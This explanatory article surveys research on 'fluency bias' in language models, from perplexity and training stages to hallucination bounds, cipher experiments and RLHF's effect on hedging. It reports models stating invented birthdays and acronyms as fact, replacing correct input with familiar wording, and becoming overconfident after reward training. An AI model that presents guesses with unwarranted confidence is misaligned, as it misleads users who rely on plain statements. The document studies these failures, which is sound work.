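# Fluency bias in language models: why fluent answers win over precise or cautious ones

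## What fluency bias means and how models are trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give a smooth, complete-sounding answer when a more precise or cautious one would serve the user better. This pattern, loosely called fluency bias, appears in very different kinds of requests.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, adding "if you know", and got three different wrong dates. Or suppose a shop uses a model to sort customer reviews and instructs it to reply only "positive" or "negative". The model might reply, "This review is positive overall, with one small complaint about delivery", which is polite and accurate but unusable in software that accepts only one word. Or a traveller might ask how long the flight to San Jose takes, and the model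 might give a time for the city in California without mentioning San José in Costa Rica.

The better reply would have been an admission of ignorance about the birthday, a bare label for the shop, and a question back to the traveller. Real requests do not always have just one kind of better reply. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). All three gave specific, wrong expansions. ChatGPT's answer noted that the letters have different meanings in different contexts, but still offered one. Either "I don't know" or a request for context would have been better.

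### One label, two uses

"Fluency bias" is not a settled technical term. People use it for a tendency in what a model writes, as in the cases above, and for a tendency in what a human reader, a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) or a judge model (a language model that grades the answers of other models) picks when comparing answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes the second kind, a "fluency/style bias" in judge models that favour eloquent but less accurate answers, and credits the observation to Wu and Aji.

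The two tendencies may well be causally linked. If graders favour smooth wording and developers train a model on their grades, the model should drift towards it too. But a model could write smoothly without such graders, and training might not pass their preference on, so evidence for one tendency is not yet evidence for the other.

Fluency bias is also hard to separate from related biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) distinguishes several biases in preference models, including those towards length, list formatting, technical jargon and vagueness. One of its test pairs turns a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". A grader that picks the second version is biased, but hardly towards fluent prose. As *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out, judge models also confuse qualities that researchers ask them to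 score separately, such as fluency and relevance, so a low score for one may partly reflect the other.

Fluency bias also overlaps with hallucination, the usual word for a model's confident falsehoods. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) defines a hallucination as output that is fluent yet factually incorrect. The invented birthday fits this definition, but the chatty review label and the flight time to California do not, since neither contains a false statement.

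### Three meanings of fluency

Fluency here means how natural and easy to read a text is. Researchers measure it in ways that do not always agree.

The most direct way to measure fluency is to ask for ratings. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge model rates text from 0 to 4. "Tree happy run sky computer always" gets a 0, and text indistinguishable from high-quality human writing gets a 4. The judge is told to ignore factual content, so a well-written falsehood should still get a 4. Automatic ratings can match human ones fairly well. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues rated nearly 1,200 short texts for fluency from 0 to 2, and their ratings exactly matched the judge model's on 1,004 of them.

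A cheaper way is to compute perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) gives the standard formula for a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(word | the words before it) )

In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the idea is the same. After "My aunt keeps her bees", a model might give the next three words, "in the garden", probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the average probability per word (the geometric mean) is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that average, 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words at each step. If the last word were "bath" instead, with a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity of the three words would be 20.

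The third meaning is ease of reading, which psychologists study through reading times and eye movements. One pair of sentences is enough to pull all three apart:

- "The tenant shall indemnify and hold harmless the landlord from and against any and all claims."
- "My aunt keeps her bees in the bath."

Both are grammatical and idiomatic, so a rater would probably give both high marks. The lease clause is stock legal wording and would very likely be more predictable to a language model, but most people would find the one about bees easier to read.

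Some papers nevertheless treat perplexity as equivalent to fluency. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) takes lower perplexity to mean text that is "more fluent and syntactically natural". *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) compared human fluency ratings of rewritten sentences with perplexity under GPT-2, an older model still commonly used as a yardstick. When the task was to make informal sentences formal, the two measures, averaged for each of eight systems, correlated at 0.96, but the rank correlation for individual sentences was only 0.52. When the task was to make formal sentences informal, these figures fell to 0.65 and 0.35. Perplexity can therefore rank whole systems on formal prose, but it is a poor guide to the fluency of a single casual sentence.

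Perplexity fails as a measure of fluency at the low end, because repetitive text is highly predictable. Macocco and colleagues found that the number of different words in a text tracked rated fluency more closely than perplexity did. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) tries to fix the measure by dividing the squared share of distinct word pairs in a text by the logarithm of its perplexity, which lowers the score of repetitive text.

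Text can also be too smooth without repeating itself. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) trained models to rewrite machine-made text in a human style. The human reference text had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69, while Mistral-7B's rewrites had a perplexity of only 9.03. The paper interprets this as overcorrection towards fluency, though it notes that differences in register may account for part of the gap. High perplexity is not a sign of bad prose. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o's sentences had a perplexity of about 65, roughly three times that of the most predictable system in the comparison (20.31), and the paper still counts them as fluent.

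Reading ease is also distinct from perplexity. Researchers had adopted the rule of thumb that the better a language model predicts text, the more closely its predictions match human reading behaviour. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) tested this rule in Japanese in *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* and found that it did not hold as it had in English.

So when a study reports that models or judges favour fluent text, the meaning of that result depends largely on how the study measured fluency. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), for example, examines how much perplexity can explain judge models' preference for answers in one language over another. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is to a model, and a human reader may or may not find predictable wording pleasant.

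None of these measures captures accuracy. Text can be fluent but false, like an invented birthday, or accurate but clumsy, as can happen when a model has seen little text in a language. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found the second pattern in Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language spoken in eastern Germany. Large models turning structured data into sentences averaged 4.85 out of 5 for faithfulness to the data and 3.53 for fluency, a gap of 1.32 points, compared with 0.54 in English.

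### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining, or next-token prediction, in which developers run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust the network to give a high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. Pretraining lowers the average negative logarithm of the probabilities, which is the exponent in the perplexity formula, so it lowers the perplexity of human writing. The model's own writing need not have low perplexity, however, because a perfect imitator of human text would also reproduce its unlikely tokens.

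Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. Further stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant.

The first of these stages is usually imitation. People or other models write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to predict those answers token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often comes next. Raters see two or more answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the raters, so it can pass on their tastes and add errors of its own.

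Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check without a rater. The program compares the model's final answer with a key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and rewards success. Whoever writes the scoring rule decides how to score "I don't know", which often gets no reward.

Two studies suggest different answers about which stage of training makes models fluent. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) trained models to answer in Norwegian with rewards from eight judge models, some of which wrote the language badly. The trained models' fluency was almost unrelated to that of their judges (a correlation of 0.067). One judge had a fluency score of only 67.0, but the model trained with its rewards scored 92.2. The paper hypothesizes that the fluency came from pretraining and survived because each model learned only from samples of its own writing.

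By contrast, in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that post-training had a large effect. They gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings of essays, stories, news articles and other texts, and kept the continuations to similar lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. The post-trained text also shared fewer long runs of words with a large collection of human writing.

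These findings are compatible. Grammatical, natural sentences seem to come from pretraining, and an assistant's recognisable polish from post-training. However, a detector picks up distinctive style rather than quality, and continuing a news story is a different task from answering a question whose answer is missing from the training data. Neither study shows where the invented birthday comes from.

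### Calibration, abstention and hedges

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Dawid's classic example of a weather forecaster. If she is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. She can be well calibrated without knowing which days will be wet. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could forecast 30% every morning and be well calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

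A language model's forecast can be the probability it gives to an answer. According to OpenAI's plots, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated in this sense on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. Users see only the model's words, not this probability, and the model can state an answer as fact even when it gives that answer a probability of 40%.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of answer. Some contain a strengthener, which signals certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", of the capital of Mauritania). Others contain a hedge, which they call a weakener and which signals doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"). A plain statement has neither ("It's Nouakchott"). People in their experiment relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with a strengthener,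 so leaving out the hedge affects a reader much as claiming to be sure does.

A hedge is useful only if it reflects doubt about the particular answer. Anand and colleagues list hedging among the familiar features of assistant prose, along with polished phrasing and regular structure. When a model adds "it's important to note that this may vary" to every answer, the hedge is only a stylistic habit and doesn't help the reader tell which answers to check.

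A model that abstains goes further than hedging and declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" when the exact date is uncertain, is a middle ground. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. The paper itself describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Hardly anyone would want to use such a limited system, so a fair test of caution has to count how often a model answers as well as how often its answers are right.

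### Four explanations

Researchers disagree about why fluent answers so often win over precise or cautious ones, and the main explanations differ on when in training the pattern should appear. More than one can be true. Kalai and colleagues, for example, attribute the pattern to both pretraining and the way the field evaluates its models.

- **Probable text.** Models produce whatever wording is likely given their training data, and an invented date is likelier than an admission of ignorance, so base models should show the pattern before any post-training.
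- **Rater preference.** People mark down answers that express doubt, and reward models learn to do the same, so the pattern should be weak in base models and grow during RLHF.
- **Grading.** Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so the pattern should grow wherever developers train on such scores or use them to choose between versions of a model.
- **Lack of ability.** Judging one's own knowledge, obeying a format rule and noticing a second reading are separate skills, so no single stage should produce the pattern, and each failure should fade at its own pace as models improve at the skill concerned.

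## The view that models favour probable text

Pretraining teaches a model which text is probable, and its objective has no term for truth or for whether an answer does what the user asked. On the probable-text view, this is enough to start a bias towards fluent answers. People rarely write about someone's date of birth unless they know it, so in ordinary text a date follows a mention of a birthday far more often than "I don't know" does. A model that has learned this pattern but not the date itself will usually produce a date anyway.

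Support for this view comes from experiments on tasks where probability should not matter, and from a mathematical argument about errors in models trained on perfectly accurate text.

### Tasks with only one right answer

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether next-word prediction, or autoregression, leaves traces in tasks that have little to do with predicting text. They compare these traces to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. One of their predictions was that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even if a fixed rule completely determines that answer.

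Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. The output that is most probable given an input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how common the output is in general. In a simple cipher, only one message could have produced the coded text, so the first factor is zero for every other message and the second should not matter. But a trained network's estimates are never that exact, so several messages remain possible and the more common ones gain an advantage. Suppose a coded sentence ends "a bridge of their owl". Based on the letters alone, the model might favour "owl" over "own" by nine to one, but if "own" is a thousand times more likely to end that sentence, the combined odds favour "own" by about 111 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they calculated the two factors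 separately, not that they actually do so.

For most of the tests they used three sets of sentences. The first held 100 ordinary sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second they replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and for the third they shuffled the words of the second. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on which kind of text the correct answer was:

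| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form a word from the first letters of a list | 76% | 67% |

The drop in the article-swapping task is the hardest to interpret, because the input and output contain the same words and are either both probable or both improbable. Additional tests suggested that the output's probability was the main cause. The input's probability had a weaker effect elsewhere. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into the 13-place cipher, it correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences and 11% of improbable ones.

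GPT-4 showed the same tendency when counting. In one example, the list had 29 letters and it answered 30, a much more common number in text. Across lists of up to 100 words, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is (0.84) than with how large it is (0.70).

The models' wrong answers show the bias more clearly than their scores do. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar-looking but implausible one and asked the models to decode the result. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the familiar sentence more often than they gave the correct one. They changed "otters" to "others" in a sentence about a need to collaborate, and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility". GPT-4 could barely decode text with a 10-place shift, and sometimes produced well-known lines instead, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. This fits the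 formula, because the less a model can extract from the input, the more its answer depends on the general probability of the output.

This is an unusually clear example of fluency bias, because the correct answer was in the prompt and the model replaced it with something that read better. The same tendency is useful when the odd word really is a typing error, but harmful when someone needs an exact copy of an unusual name or an unexpected result.

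"Probable" here has to mean probable given the whole prompt, not just common in general. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence written in a 2-place shift cipher, the correct answer was "This decision was influenced by the political climate", but it produced a sentence about "decryption" and a "programming language". Those words are rarer than the correct ones, but they were more probable in this prompt because the instructions mentioned ciphers, which should have had no bearing on the answer.

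In the experiments, GPT-4 also performed better on tasks that appear more often on the web. It decoded 82% of messages with a 1-place shift and 76% with a 3-place shift, but only 2% with a 2-place shift. The 2-place shift is no harder, but it is much rarer in web text because writers explaining ciphers tend to use a shift of 1, or the shift of 3 that Julius Caesar used. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse order with 32%, and alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often in web text. As a control, McCoy and colleagues had it sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which are mentioned about equally often, and accuracy was 82% and 80%.

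These comparisons are the paper's best evidence that pretraining is responsible, since human raters have no obvious reason to care more about a 3-place shift than a 2-place one. The evidence is still indirect, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both gone through post-training and the study included no base models. McCoy and colleagues left post-training aside because it is much shorter than pretraining and, they conjecture, does less to shape a model's basic nature. Their prompts didn't ask for step-by-step working, so the results show that improbable answers are harder for models, not that models can't produce them.

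### Models that reason before answering

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. This training could have weakened the influence of next-word prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study with o1. On the shift cipher, o1 still scored higher when the answer was most probable (92%) than when it was least probable (47%), though both scores were far above GPT-4's.

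OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports its length in tokens, which gives another measure of difficulty. On all four tasks in this part of the study, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable.

The effect of task frequency had weakened much more. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of the tasks. Because it scored nearly perfectly on several of them, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters to sort the list, it again did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. o1 also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters, the rarer version, than from first letters, even though its accuracy was almost the same (99.9% and 100%).

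McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which probability could still influence o1. It writes its chain of thought one token at a time, so the chain may drift towards familiar wording. And if the model in effect weighs several lines of reasoning, it may favour one because the answer looks plausible. They propose adding components that make no probabilistic judgements, such as a module that runs Python code. A short program that shifts letters, for example, works equally well whether the word is a probable one, such as "others", or a less probable one, such as "otters".

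The reasoning models released since o1 are far stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. But they show that heavy reinforcement learning for reasoning reduced the traces of next-word prediction in one model without removing them.

Reasoning helps most when the answer is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. But spelling a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, and for facts like that, the case that pretraining causes errors rests on a proof.

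### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues asked whether a base model would still produce falsehoods if its training text contained none. A model that only repeated its training documents would not, and neither would one that always said "I don't know". But both would be bad models of language, and the proof concerns models that fit their training text well.

It compares writing valid statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Anyone who can reliably write valid statements can presumably also recognise them, so if recognising them is hard, writing them must be at least as hard. The argument has four steps.

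1. Take all the plausible strings a model might produce and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Training text comes from a distribution p, which contains only valid strings. The base model is another distribution, p̂, which tries to match p.
2. Set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are strings drawn from p, with the correct label "valid". The other half are strings picked uniformly at random from E, with the correct label "error".
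3. Use the base model to take the test. If it gives a string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, count that as the answer "valid". Otherwise count it as "error".
4. Compare the model's mistakes on the test with the errors it makes when it writes.

The result is a lower limit on the errors in the model's own writing:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

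- **err** is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model gets wrong.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong for each way to be right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Take all the strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the total probability they have in the training distribution.

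The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it has given that string a probability above 1/|E|, but the string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake counts at least twice as much in the model's output as in its test score. If the model rejects valid strings, it has given low probabilities to text that occurs in training. A calibrated model gives its low-probability strings about the same total probability as they have in training. The valid strings among them can account for a probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest of the total has to go to errors.

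If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies the valid half of the test and classifies the other half correctly, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

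Now suppose the model knows many birthdays and gets only 10% of the test wrong. There are still 364 wrong dates for each right one, so

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − δ ≈ 0.197 − δ

If "I don't know" also counts as valid, each person has two valid responses and the middle term becomes 2/364, which lowers the limit slightly to 0.195 − δ. A well-calibrated model that misjudges a tenth of the statements it is given would therefore make errors in nearly a fifth of the statements it writes.

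The bound is informative only when δ is small. A model that always says "I don't know" has an error rate of zero, but if the training text nearly always gives a date, its δ is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gives its high-probability strings too much probability in total, scaling them all down a little would improve its predictions of the training text, and any model flexible enough to make that adjustment should learn to make it during training. According to the theorem, then, a base model can avoid errors only by fitting its training text less well.

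The proof also helps to explain why models so rarely admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower limit. It has memorised every answer in its training text. For questions whose answers it has never seen, it says "I don't know" exactly as often as writers do when they discuss that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. If 99 writers in a hundred know a certain birthday and one admits ignorance, the model says "I don't know" only 1% of the time and guesses the other 99%, although it doesn't know the date.

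### Facts that appear only once

Is-It-Valid links one unknown error rate to another. To get a figure, Kalai and colleagues used an estimate that Alan Turing devised for events missing from a sample. It is based on the number of events seen only once, which is a sign of how many remain unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she has seen only once, Turing's estimate of the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is 20 in 100.

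The same reasoning applies to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many questions concern birthdays the text never mentions. The model can only guess at those, because its training gave it no information about them. It may still get the birthdays that appear once right, since it could memorise them.

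In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance and shrinks slowly as N grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is a little under 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. "At least about 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for a very large body of text. No guarantee could be much higher, since the calibrated model described above makes errors at almost exactly the singleton rate.

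The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover questions put to a model or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of the earlier bounds contains an error term that grows with the training text. For a large enough corpus, that bound guarantees nothing, so it does not rule out reducing hallucination to zero with more data. The paper offers a different bound that depends on the "innovation rate", or how often a model goes beyond what it has observed. A model that does so at all must, with high probability, hallucinate at a comparable rate, however large its corpus.

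Both bounds concern facts that a model cannot infer from other facts. Many questions people ask are about facts that follow patterns, and a model can answer these correctly even when the answer is not in its training text. Vempala introduced the work of Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical" in a talk, and the 20% figure is an illustration, since nobody counted birthdays in a real corpus for the paper.

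### How much probability explains

The cipher experiments and the proof both trace errors to pretraining, but through different mechanisms. In the cipher tests, the model had the information it needed but replaced it with more familiar wording. In the birthday case, the model lacked the information, and a wrong date is no more fluent than the right one. Familiarity may explain why the model gives a date instead of saying it doesn't know, but it doesn't affect which wrong date the model gives.

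Kalai and colleagues also reject the popular idea that models make things up because they are "merely autocomplete". Their proof applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, not only next-word prediction, and they note that human speakers also produce one word at a time. In the abstract of a new version of the work, published in *Nature* in May 2026, they attribute the initial pressure towards hallucination to "next-word pretraining". This is consistent with their earlier position, because next-word prediction is the usual way to fit such a distribution. But switching to another method of fitting text would not, by itself, stop models from inventing birthdays.

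The theory also does not cover every kind of fluency bias. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. This answer does not count as an error under their definition, which depends only on the prompt and the response. The same is true of the answer given to the traveller who wanted San José in Costa Rica.

Another difficulty is that the most probable text is often bad. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared ways of choosing words from a model's probabilities. Methods that searched for the most probable continuation produced text that was bland, incoherent or stuck in loops. Picking words at random from the whole distribution was also flawed because the model's estimates for the many very unlikely words were unreliable. Nucleus sampling, which discards the unlikely words and picks at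 random from the rest, produced the best long texts as judged by human ratings and variety. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that two models with the same perplexity could produce very different text, and that training a model against repetition and similar faults improved its text, according to human judges.

Models that simply wrote whatever was most probable would not be especially fluent. Defenders can answer that their view requires only that a familiar answer has an advantage over an unfamiliar one, and that this advantage need not lead to loops in short answers closely tied to a prompt. McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-4 on a setting that takes the top-ranked token at each step, and its mistakes were mostly sensible sentences. Nucleus sampling may even strengthen the bias, since it can discard a rare word that is correct. But if raw probability does not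 guarantee good prose, defenders need something else, such as the sampling method or post-training, to explain why an assistant's answers are so polished.

Supporters also disagree about how permanent the problem is. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. In part of their argument, they list all possible models and all possible questions, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on, so that every model is wrong at least once. This shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not how often models would get ordinary questions wrong. It also counts any failure to give the right answer as a hallucination, even declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination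 is inevitable only for base models that fit their training text. Later training can move a model away from that text, and they say it ideally should remove the errors that pretraining leaves behind.

A pure pretraining account has the most trouble explaining why assistants often differ from the base models they are built from. By some measures, assistants hedge less than their base models, and GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Pretraining can't explain these differences because the base model and the assistant share it. One reply is that the imitation stage of post-training also teaches the model to predict text, in this case example answers by writers who usually knew their subject. This could make confident answers even more probable, but it would not explain changes that appear only when developers begin to reward some answers over others.

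## The view that raters and reward models mark down hedging

The rater-preference view holds that assistants hedge less than their base models because of RLHF. Suppose a rater is asked to compare two answers to "What is the capital of Mauritania?", "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". The first looks more helpful, and a rater who doesn't know the capital can't tell whether the doubt in the second was justified. On this view, a slight dislike of hedges is enough to reduce hedging if training magnifies it, even if raters don't like false answers.

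### From a rater's choice to a reward

Most reward models rely on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same request. If the rewards are equal, the probability that A beats B is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if higher by 3, it is 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a request changes nothing. Developers adjust the reward model to minimise the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the raters' choices. Because each answer gets a single number, any feature that tends to occur in chosen answers can raise that number, including the absence of a hedge.

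When developers train the language model on these rewards, they also keep it from moving too far from where it started. A constant, β, sets how strongly the training holds it back. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the model that strikes the best balance:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

This formula shows how training can amplify a small dislike of hedging. Suppose raters prefer the plain version of an answer to the hedged version in 55 of 100 comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Suppose also that the model starts out hedging half its answers. If β is 1, the ideal trained model hedges 45% of the time, which matches the raters' split. If β is 0.1, it hedges 12% of the time. If β is 0.02, the value that Lamparth and colleagues used in their experiment,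 it hedges about once in 23,000 answers.

Real training stops well short of this ideal but pushes in the same direction, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether the model had reason to doubt its answer. The scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce models that hedge at different rates.

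### Hedges before and after RLHF

Besides their experiment with users, Zhou and colleagues tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models available in 2023. They asked each model 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. When the prompt simply asked the question, about 5% of answers contained any marker of confidence or doubt. When the prompt requested such a marker, 65% did. Across all prompts except the simple one, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% contained a hedge.

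On a test where random guesses would be wrong 75% of the time, 47% of the answers with a strengthener were wrong, compared with 68% of those with a hedge. The models' hedges were therefore some indication of which answers to doubt, though the models seldom hedged unprompted.

Zhou and colleagues compared three models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family to find where the preference for strengtheners came from. The base model, davinci, produced more hedges than strengtheners, and so did text-davinci-002, which was further trained on example answers. But text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, produced more strengtheners than hedges. LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between their base and chat versions.

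The result for text-davinci-002 counts against the idea that assistants sound sure because they imitate knowledgeable writers, since that model had already been trained by imitation. But the LLaMA-2 comparison covers imitation and RLHF together, so the evidence that separates the two stages comes from three old models made by one company.

Zhou and colleagues also used an open reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, to score replies to questions about capital cities. The replies used 30 phrasings that language models often produce. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges implies that a rater would prefer the plain statement by odds of exp(5.89), or about 361 to 1, which is 99.7% of comparisons. By the same formula, a strengthener would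 beat a hedge in about 94% of comparisons and lose to a plain statement in about 96%.

These percentages were calculated as if averages were the scores of single answers. The replies were only openings, such as "I think it's", without a city. In a full answer the reward model would have other content to score, so 5.89 probably overstates how much one hedge lowers the score.

The choices in the reward model's training data show a much weaker preference against hedging than the model's scores do. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, the corresponding reward gap is about 0.18, less than a thirtieth of the gap in the model's scores.

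The raters did not favour certainty either. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters chose plain texts a little more often than texts with strengtheners. Training on these choices would therefore reward a model most for dropping markers of both certainty and uncertainty. The model would still mislead its users, because they treat plain statements as confident ones.

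The small difference for hedges may reflect accuracy rather than a dislike of the wording. Hedged answers were more often wrong in the multiple-choice test, and if the same is true of the texts that raters compared, a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject more of them. Lamparth and colleagues also cite evidence that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive text, so raters could reward confident answers without preferring confident wording. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the answer's quality requires an experiment that changes the wording but keeps the answer the same.

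### The same answer with a different confidence score

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. They used RewardBench, a standard test for reward models made up of pairs of better and worse answers. They added a line to each answer giving a confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

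When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the models rated the more confident copy higher, for both better and worse answers. When Leng and colleagues gave the better answers low confidence scores and the worse ones high scores, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they had without scores. The main results cover the reward model ArmoRM and a version of Tulu 2 trained directly on preference pairs, which can also rate answers.

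Leng and colleagues then ran RLHF themselves, on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had only been through the imitation stage. Standard RLHF generally made the models more accurate but less well calibrated. This is better evidence about cause than comparing released models, because the researchers controlled the starting point and knew what they had changed.

They also tested two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during RLHF:

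1. Remove the confidence score from the answer and calculate the reward for what remains.
2. Compare this reward with a running average of recent rewards.
3. If the reward is at or above the average, add 0.5 × |reward| × (confidence − 0.5), with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is below the average, subtract the same quantity.

Suppose the running average reward is 1. An answer with a reward of 2 gets a final reward of 2.4 if the model states its confidence as 9 out of 10, but only 1.7 if it states 2 out of 10. High confidence lowers the final reward for a weaker answer. An answer with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.4 at 9 out of 10 and about 0.58 at 2 out of 10.

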